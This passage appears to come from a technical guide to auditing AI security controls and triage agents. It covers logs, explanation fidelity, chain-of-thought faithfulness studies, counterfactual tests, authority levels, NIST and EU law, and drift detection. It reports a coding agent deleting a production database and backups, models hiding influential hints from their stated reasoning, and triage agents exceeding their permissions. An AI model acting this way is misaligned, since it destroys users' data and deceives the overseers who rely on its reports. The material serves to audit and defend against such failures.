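An agent can leave four different records behind, and vendors may offer any of them as an explanation.

| Record | What it can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log of queries and actions | Which searches ran, what they returned and what the agent changed | Which results mattered to the verdict |
| Cited evidence | Whether the records exist and contain what the agent attributes to them | Whether they influenced the verdict |
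| Written justification | Whether the argument fits the evidence and the organisation's rules | Whether the argument produced the verdict |
| Intermediate reasoning text | Some influences that the justification omits | Influences that the model never wrote down |

The log is the most reliable of these if the software that runs the searches writes it, rather than the model. *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security vendor's product chief, describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and several backups in nine seconds. The agent later said that it had guessed and had not checked its assumptions, but it generated that answer only when asked. A time-stamped record of each command, with the state of the system before and after, would at least have established what happened.

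An auditor can also use a log to find weak dismissals. Across the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared, 1,148 dismissals followed investigations in which no search returned any records, and 211 of the dismissed alerts (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so these dismissals were no better than closing alerts at random. An auditor can find these dismissals without reading any of the agent's reasons, as long as the log records whether a search found nothing or failed to run.

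A simple program can check the evidence an explanation cites by looking up every cited value in the log. *eX-NIDS* (2025) found explanations of network flows that cited values absent from the input, including a minimum time to live of 254. GPT-4 almost always referred to features that were in the input, but Llama 3 did so only about 80% of the time.

A citation that accurately reports a false record is harder to catch. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models notes from an analysis program and had them look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions. Some of the notes were false. Notes that wrongly described a missing safety check as present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that wrongly described an existing check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because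 the models tended to look for the check and find it.

A triage agent might accept another tool's "file scanned, no threat found" in the same way. Liu and Gao verified each note in a separate call to the model, then showed the model which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

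The written justification that most people read may have had no part in the verdict. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose model returns a label, then a confidence value, then a one-sentence rationale. A language model writes from left to right, so if it keeps to that order, the rationale cannot have produced the label. A second call then lists the supporting evidence but cannot change the label, so Kong and colleagues test the list by changing the input.

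A justification can also be correct without being faithful to the model's actual reasons. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) scores explanations from 1 to 5 by how well they agree with a description of the real attack. This measures whether the analyst would learn the truth about the attack, but the model could still have flagged the activity for some other reason.

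A control can tie its verdict to its reasons by calculating the verdict from them. In *MARS* (2026), a language model makes claims about a suspected malware file, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed formula outside the model turns them into a score. An auditor can repeat the calculation and see how much each claim contributed. The claims may still be false, and the model may make different ones the next time it reads the same file.

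### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This reasoning could have influenced the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. To test whether the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, researchers introduce a known influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

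Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a different figure for the same experiment, putting the rate at less than 20%.

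Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the suggested answer. Young then used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

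The models' answers acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. The rate was lowest for the hint about an earlier answer, at 35.5%, and was 53.9% for the professor hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's possible explanations are that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader standard. The rates also depend on the method of judging, since a second method gave an average of 82.6% on the same answers. These percentages are therefore more useful for showing that omissions are common than for predicting how often a particular product will leave something out.

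The final answer reveals less than the reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with that hint.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
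| Neither | 11.8% |

An auditor who saw only the final answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The figures for the reasoning text may be too high, because the word search counts words such as "source" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Even so, an organisation that buys a triage agent should ask for access to the intermediate reasoning as well as the justification.

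That access may become less useful. Young cites a 2025 warning by Korbak and colleagues that rewarding only the final answer during training can make a model's reasoning harder to read and less faithful, because the reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A hinted question requires little reasoning because the model can copy the answer, but an investigation across several logs might require a lot. None of the hint experiments tested a triage agent, so they may exaggerate how often reasoning is unfaithful on difficult alerts. Easy alerts, which an agent could close from the rule name alone,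 are more like the hinted questions.

Early answering, a test described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), is a simple way to find out how much a particular agent depends on its reasoning. It compares the model's answer with and without the reasoning. If an agent gives the same verdict on 95 of 100 alerts when it must answer at once from the same evidence, the written reasoning was probably unnecessary for those 95.

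### When a language model puts scores into prose

In other products, a conventional detector gives the verdict, an attribution method scores the features, and a language model only describes the scores. An explanation is right only if the scores match the detector and the description matches the scores. If 90% of the score lists match the detector and 95% of the descriptions match their scores, only about 86% of the explanations are right, assuming the errors are independent.

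*HiFi-XAI* (Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for network traffic. Its attribution method is a version of Shapley values that is meant to fill in missing features with plausible values based on the remaining ones. In a test on a dataset with 46 features, removing the 30 that this method ranked highest lowered a random forest's recall by 63 percentage points, compared with about one point when the features were ranked by SHAP.

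The difference is large, but the published results include no random ranking for comparison, and removing 30 of 46 features is drastic. The ranking also combines scores from many flows, so the test doesn't check the explanation of any single alert. The published algorithm fills in missing features from a model of similar flows without considering the flow's remaining values, so it can still produce the impossible combinations it was meant to prevent.

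Awasthi and colleagues tested the prose by comparing 100 generated descriptions with descriptions that people had written, and found very high similarity in wording (0.91 out of 1) and meaning (0.99). But they did not compare the prose with the feature scores. This matters because "packet length counted towards the alert" and "packet length counted against the alert" have nearly the same wording and opposite meanings. One of their published examples attributes an alert to slow, covert data theft without naming any features, so nobody could check it against the scores.

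*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) shows how to compare an explanation's prose with the table of scores. For each feature the prose mentions, a language model extracts its rank, its value, and whether it counted for or against the verdict, then looks for mismatches with the table. In the phishing example with four features, the new domain scored 0.45 and the urgent wording 0.06. A description that listed the urgent wording as the main reason would fail on rank, even if the scores themselves had passed every removal test. A person should check a sample of the extractions, since they also come from a language model.

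The direction of a feature's effect needs particular attention. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had several models describe scores from credit decisions. The models gave at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset, but sometimes reversed a feature's effect. In 86% of these reversals, the model presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection. Some of those features, such as having no checking account, merely sound bad.

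Similar errors can occur in security. In the Android example, permission to read the address book counted slightly towards the app being harmless, but a language model could easily describe it as a sign of malware. A fixed sentence template would avoid this error, but Ziems and colleagues found that people understood GPT-4's descriptions better than a template's. A reasonable compromise is to have the model write the descriptions and block any that don't match the table.

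### Auditing by internal features

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity can look there for the reasons behind its decisions. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, July 2026) proposes this kind of audit for language models that control mobile networks. Such a model might decide when to hand a phone over from one cell to the next. One standard condition for a handover, called A3, holds if the neighbouring cell's signal, after certain adjustments, exceeds the current cell's by more than a set margin. For example, the condition holds if the margin is 4 decibels and the neighbour's adjusted signal is 5 decibels stronger.

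The proposed audit has three steps:

1. Write a short program that determines whether the condition holds in a given situation. Run the model on many situations and find the internal features that are much more active when it does. A sparse autoencoder supplies these features. It is a separate network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of components, only a few of which are active at once.
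2. Remove those features and see whether the model's decisions get worse. Compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random features, and check that decisions about other matters suffer much less.
3. For each live decision, check whether the features are active when the condition holds, and whether the decision follows them. If the features are inactive, the model may have used a shortcut. If they are active but the decision contradicts them, the model represented the condition without acting on it.

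Jiang and colleagues carried out the first two steps on a small model that answers questions about recorded network signals. They found features for 12 of 15 concepts. Removing the 58 features linked to handovers lowered accuracy on handover questions from 96% to 0%, and on other questions by 8.5 percentage points. Removing 58 random features changed accuracy by less than two points in either group. These results are strong evidence that the model's correct answers about handovers depend on those features, although the model answered only 59.2% of all test questions correctly.

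The third step is still a proposal. Nobody has tested it on a live network, measured how often its alarms correspond to real faults, or found out whether it is fast enough to block bad decisions. It also can't prove that a particular decision used the features, since they could be active while something else determined the outcome. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the features could exploit this by keeping them active.

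For a security control, the method would work best on conditions that someone can write down exactly, such as "this address has failed ten logins in a minute". Like formal proof, it can't cover a condition like "this activity is malicious". The audit also requires white-box access, which customers of a hosted agent usually lack.

An auditor with access to a model's internal features can save time by ranking them with SHAP instead of removing them, but the rankings may be inaccurate. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the two approaches on 116 features and found a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 between SHAP scores and the features' measured importance. The scores also did not reliably show the direction of the effect.

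### Changing one piece of evidence

A customer without white-box access can still change the evidence and see what the agent does. *Position* (2026) describes altering whatever the model identified as decisive in its reasoning, then checking whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. Kong and colleagues did this with their detector, which reads messages between industrial machines. They kept only the evidence the model cited, then removed only that evidence, then made the one change the model predicted would reverse its verdict. They report that the cited evidence often affected the verdict.

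For a triage agent, the test runs as follows:

1. Choose past alerts and make a copy of the logs that the agent can search. Run the agent on each alert several times without changes, to see how often its verdict varies by chance.
2. Find the fact that the justification treats as decisive. Write down what the verdict should be if that fact were different.
3. Change the fact in every record where it appears, so that the logs remain consistent and possible. Then run the whole investigation again.
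4. Compare the verdict and the stated reason with the originals, and check the log to see whether the agent found the changed records.
5. As a control, repeat the test with a fact that should not matter.

In one case from Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA dismissed an alert about seven mailbox logins in three minutes, partly because all came from a single internal address. An auditor could change that address to an external one. If the justification was faithful, AIDA should be more likely to escalate the alert, and should mention the external address when it does.

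| Verdict | Stated reason | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The fact influences the verdict as stated |
| Changes | Doesn't mention the changed fact | The fact influences the verdict, but the justification leaves it out |
| Stays the same | Drops the fact and gives another reason | Other evidence was sufficient, or the model fits its reasons to the verdict |
| Stays the same | Still cites the old fact | The agent missed the new evidence or invented the citation |

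Suppose an auditor tests 60 alerts. Three verdicts change when the agent reruns the same alerts, and 42 change when the auditor alters the decisive fact in each one. Of the 42 new justifications, 33 mention the altered fact. Chance may account for about three of the other nine, so in roughly six cases the fact probably changed the verdict without appearing in the justification. If the agent ran different searches the second time, the auditor can repeat those cases with the search results held fixed to find out whether the altered fact or the new searches changed the verdict.

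This test starts from the reasons the agent gave, so it can miss influences the agent never mentions. The auditor should therefore also plant misleading text. One version could add a note that an earlier review closed the alert as harmless, since the models in Young's experiment were least likely to acknowledge a hint about their own earlier answer. Another could add a false assurance from a different security tool. The auditor then counts how many attacks the agent dismisses only when the planted text is present, and how many of its justifications for those dismissals mention that text.

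Short tests can indicate how an agent will behave on longer investigations. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) found that agents' responses to changed evidence in sets of five documents predicted the direction and size of shifts in their decisions after they had read 45. But the short test missed some cases in which the documents could sway an agent, so a few of the test alerts should have as many surrounding records as the agent would find in daily use.

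## Deciding how much authority the control gets and rechecking it

Once the tests are finished, someone has to decide what the control may do. A detector that isn't good enough to cut off a server may still be good enough to warn an analyst, so the decision needs more options than yes or no. Four levels of authority cover most cases. Each level needs its own evidence plus the evidence for every level above it in the table.

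| Level | What the control does | Harm of a wrong action | Additional evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Adds a score to a case that a person is already investigating | A few wasted minutes | Recall and false positive rate on later data |
| Alert | Opens a new case | A fuller queue, in which real attacks may go unnoticed | False alarms within the team's capacity, and features relevant to the attack |
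| Act after approval | Prepares a block for a person to confirm | Lost work, if the person misses the mistake | Faithful explanations, and a trial in which approvers rejected wrong proposals |
| Act alone | Blocks, isolates or closes cases itself | Lost work until someone notices and undoes it | Tests on another network and with hostile inputs, and a rehearsed way to undo the action |

An organisation should set the level of authority for each action, not for the control as a whole. The same detector might isolate a laptop without approval but need approval to isolate the payroll server. Dismissing an alert is also an action, and a triage agent that does so is acting alone. Its mistakes are hard to undo because nobody sees them.

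A rough calculation shows when acting alone makes sense. Let p be the precision of the verdicts that trigger the action, W the average harm of a wrong action, and B the harm that acting at once prevents in a real attack, compared with waiting for approval. Acting alone is better on average if pB > (1 − p)W, which means

p > W / (W + B)

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop wastes half an hour of work, and isolating it immediately during a real attack saves 4.5 hours of repairs. Immediate isolation then saves time overall if the control's precision exceeds 10%. If wrongly isolating the payroll server wastes 400 hours across the company, and isolating it immediately during a real attack saves 100, precision has to exceed 80%.

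The formula assumes that approvers catch every wrong action, so it makes approval look better than it is. It also uses averages, which can hide a rare disaster. An action that could endanger a patient or destroy the only copy of a file should need approval however high the control's precision. Some actions are only partly reversible. An administrator can unlock an account in seconds, but the employee may already have missed a deadline.

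Each action also needs an owner. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advise organisations to assign responsibility for defensive actions such as automated blocking. They also suggest measuring how often people override the control. A low override rate can mean either that the control is usually right or that approvers have stopped checking. Adding a few proposals known to be wrong would show whether they still check.

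### An acceptance record

Suppose a company wants an intrusion detector to block outside addresses for ten minutes without human approval. The detector inspects a million flows a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. Before testing, the company writes down its limits, with at least one check for each of the five claims a verifier may want to support. The limits and results in this example are invented.

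| Check | Limit | Result | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on the following month's traffic | At least 90% | 93% | Yes |
| False positive rate on 200,000 harmless flows | At most 0.03% | 0.015% | Yes |
| Recall on another company's network | At least 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Blocks whose top features an expert can link to the attack | At least 95% of 300 | 97% | Yes |
| Same verdict when an attack comes from a different machine | At least 95% of 200 | 99% | Yes |
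| Blocks that lapse when the top five features are removed | At least 80% of 300 | 88%, against 12% for random features | Yes |
| The same removal test on attacks that a hired team has disguised | At least 75% of 100 | 81% | Yes |
| Harmless addresses that the hired team can get blocked | None in 50 attempts | 6 | **No** |
| Wrong proposals that analysts accept | At most 25% of 72 | 18% | Yes |
| Time to undo a block | At most 2 minutes in 20 drills | 70 seconds at worst | Yes |

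The detector would make about 930 correct blocks and 150 wrong ones a day, a precision of 86%. If a wrong block wastes one hour and making a correct block immediately saves two, the detector needs a precision of only 33% to break even, so on these figures it could act on its own.

The failed check rules that out. In six attempts, the hired team forged a supplier's address and the detector blocked the supplier. An attacker could do this repeatedly, and the precision measured on ordinary traffic would no longer apply. The company therefore restricts the detector to acting after approval. An approver can look up the address and see that it belongs to a supplier, which the detector can't do. At 70 seconds each, 1,080 approvals a day would take 21 hours, the work of about three analysts, unless the software groups flows from the same address.

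If the detector had failed the removal test, the company should have restricted it to sending alerts with the raw evidence attached. Requiring approval would have been the wrong remedy, because approvers would have been reading false reasons.

To regain the higher level, the company could allow automatic blocks only for addresses that have completed a TCP connection. A sender with a forged address normally can't complete one, because the replies go to the address's real owner. The hired team would then repeat its attempts. Even if all 50 failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%, so a larger test would be sensible.

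The record should also contain the fingerprints of the model and the explanation software, the permitted actions, the owner's name, an end date, and a list of what nobody tested. If the hired team used only TCP, for instance, this detector's list would include attacks over UDP.

### What NIST's guidance asks for

The current revision of NIST SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* (NIST, 2022), gives a general method for verifying that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. It lists three assessment methods: examine, interview and test. For the detector above, an assessor would examine the acceptance record and the origin of the training data, interview the owner and some approvers, and test the detector by running attacks through it. Each method can reveal problems the others miss. For example, an interview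 might reveal that analysts routinely skip an approval step described in a document.

The method is flexible, so the organisation still has to choose its own limits for fidelity or recall. NIST's principles for explainable AI help to decide what to measure. NIST (2021) proposes four:

- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- **Meaningful:** the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
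- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output. This is fidelity.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Vendors often offer a confidence score as evidence that their product meets the last principle, but a model can produce a very high score for an input unlike anything in its training data.

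The Cyber AI Profile is closer to the subject but unfinished. Megas and colleagues recommend explaining the AI's findings about possible attacks, with context and confidence scores. They also recommend human checks before the control acts and rules for when to withdraw it. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions that spring. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as reviewing comments. The new name follows an executive order that directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. The framework behind the profile is voluntary, so private companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or another rule requires it.

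### When EU law requires an explanation

The EU's AI Act reserves most of its duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Inside Privacy's *When is a safety component of radio equipment a high-risk AI system* lists these duties as risk management, data quality, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most security controls probably fall outside the high-risk class.

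Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. But according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components". A detector that only protects a power company's network is therefore not high-risk on this ground.

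Annex III also covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. A bank that reused its fraud score to decide who gets a loan could no longer rely on that exception. Detectors that look for disloyal staff may also fall under Annex III, because another entry covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

According to the European Commission, a system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. Recital 55 does not settle these cases. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* relays a report that the Commission expected AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices to be high-risk. An amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, suggests otherwise, because it limits safety functions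 to those meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A maker of connected medical devices should still get legal advice.

The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

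The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a control whether or not it is high-risk. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

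The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to show how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

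"Actually applied" seems to require fidelity, since a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model would not describe what happened to the data. The court's suggestion about different data is essentially a counterfactual explanation, so checking that the stated change reverses the model's verdict may matter more here than the tests for feature scores.

Having a person approve each decision does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the same court treated the agency's score as itself an automated decision where the lender relied on it heavily. Having an analyst confirm every account closure without checking it would be a weak defence.

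For most security decisions, however, neither the AI Act nor Article 22 requires an explanation. This includes dropping a port scan, quarantining a file or isolating a server. Asking an employee for a second code at login is also unlikely to count as a significant effect, though locking a customer out of a bank account for a month might. A buyer who wants explanations that the law doesn't require has to make them a term of the contract.

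### Why the evidence expires

An acceptance record describes one model on one kind of traffic at one time. Attackers change their tools. Beltiukov and colleagues removed obvious shortcuts from detectors, but the detectors still missed more attacks when the password-guessing program changed. Harmless traffic changes too, for example when a company moves its files to a cloud service. Retraining can change the reasons for a model's verdicts even if its test scores stay the same.

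A vendor may also replace the model behind an online service without telling anyone. The customer can detect this by submitting the same stored inputs every night and comparing the scores with the original scores. If the product is a language model whose answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, the customer first has to measure that normal variation.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with CADE

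Researchers call such changes concept drift. One way to notice drift before the attacks have labels is to look for inputs unlike the training data. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) built *CADE*, which runs beside the detector, flags these inputs and explains what is unfamiliar about each.

Like Kitsune, CADE uses an autoencoder, but its training adds a penalty for each pair of samples, where d is the distance between their compressed versions:

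- same class: d²
- different classes: max(0, m − d)²

The first penalty pulls samples of the same class together, and the second pushes different classes apart until they are at least m from each other. Each class then forms a cluster. For a new input, CADE measures the distance dᵢ to the centre of each cluster i and compares it with the distances that are normal for that cluster:

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − medianᵢ| / MADᵢ

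The median is the training samples' median distance, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much those distances typically vary. If the smallest Aᵢ is above 3.5, the input counts as drifting. Suppose port scans have a median distance of 2 from their centre, with a MAD of 0.5. A new flow at a distance of 5 from that centre has an Aᵢ of (5 − 2)/0.5 = 6. If its values for all other classes are also above 3.5, CADE reports it as drifting.

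To explain the result, CADE looks for a small set of features that make the input unfamiliar. It replaces them with values from a typical sample of the nearest class and measures how far the input moves towards that class's centre. Yang and colleagues chose distance because LIME and similar methods depend on inputs crossing a boundary, and drifting inputs often lie too far from the known classes to cross one when only a few features change.

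CADE was tested on 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families and on network traffic with three kinds of attack. In each test, one family or attack was left out of the training data to see whether CADE recognised it as new. The average F1 was 0.96 on both datasets. This is strong evidence that CADE can spot an entirely new family, but gradual changes within a known family may be harder to detect.

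CADE's alarms are also subject to the base-rate problem. If it wrongly reported 0.5% of a million familiar flows a day, analysts would get 5,000 false reports daily. It is more practical to watch the daily share of unfamiliar flows and examine a sample when that share rises.

CADE's explanation describes its own autoencoder, so it doesn't explain the detector's verdict. CADE also can't detect a change in what familiar behaviour means. If attackers start using the company's own remote-support tool, their traffic may look exactly like last year's harmless sessions.

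A drift warning can lower the control's authority for a single input. The detector could keep blocking familiar attacks by itself but send unfamiliar ones to an analyst. This would apply NIST's principle of knowledge limits.

### When to recheck

The acceptance record should name the events that reopen it, because people are reluctant to restrict a control that seems to be working.

| Event | What to repeat | Authority in the meantime |
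|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model, or changed scores on the stored inputs | Every check in the record | Act after approval, or restore the old version |
| New explanation software or a new baseline | Removal, stability and blank-explanation tests | Alert, for actions that need approval |
| A new site or type of device | Detection performance, relevance and shortcut tests on its traffic | Alert at that site only |
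| A sharp rise in unfamiliar inputs | Recall and false positive rate on a freshly labelled sample | Alert for the unfamiliar inputs |
| A missed attack or a harmful block | An explanation of that verdict, a search for similar ones, and the hostile-input tests | One level lower for that action |
| A sharp rise or fall in overrides | The trial with wrong proposals | Unchanged, unless approvers accept too many |
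| The end date, for example after six months | Detection performance and fidelity on recent data | Alert, if nobody has finished the checks in time |

Megas and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what should trigger a return to an earlier version. They add that recovery from an incident includes checking that AI-based defences are reliable again. An earlier version needs this check too, since attackers may have changed their methods since it was last tested. The incident practices that NIST and two other US agencies wrote for AI developers are a useful precedent for handling triage agents that have exceeded their permissions. According to ExecutiveGov, these practices include confirming containment before the agents resume work.

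A repaired detector also needs new test data. Developers usually add the attack it missed to the training set, so catching that attack again shows only that the retraining worked. The company should test the detector on variants that the developers haven't seen, and on a recent sample of harmless traffic, because retraining may also have caused it to block legitimate activity.
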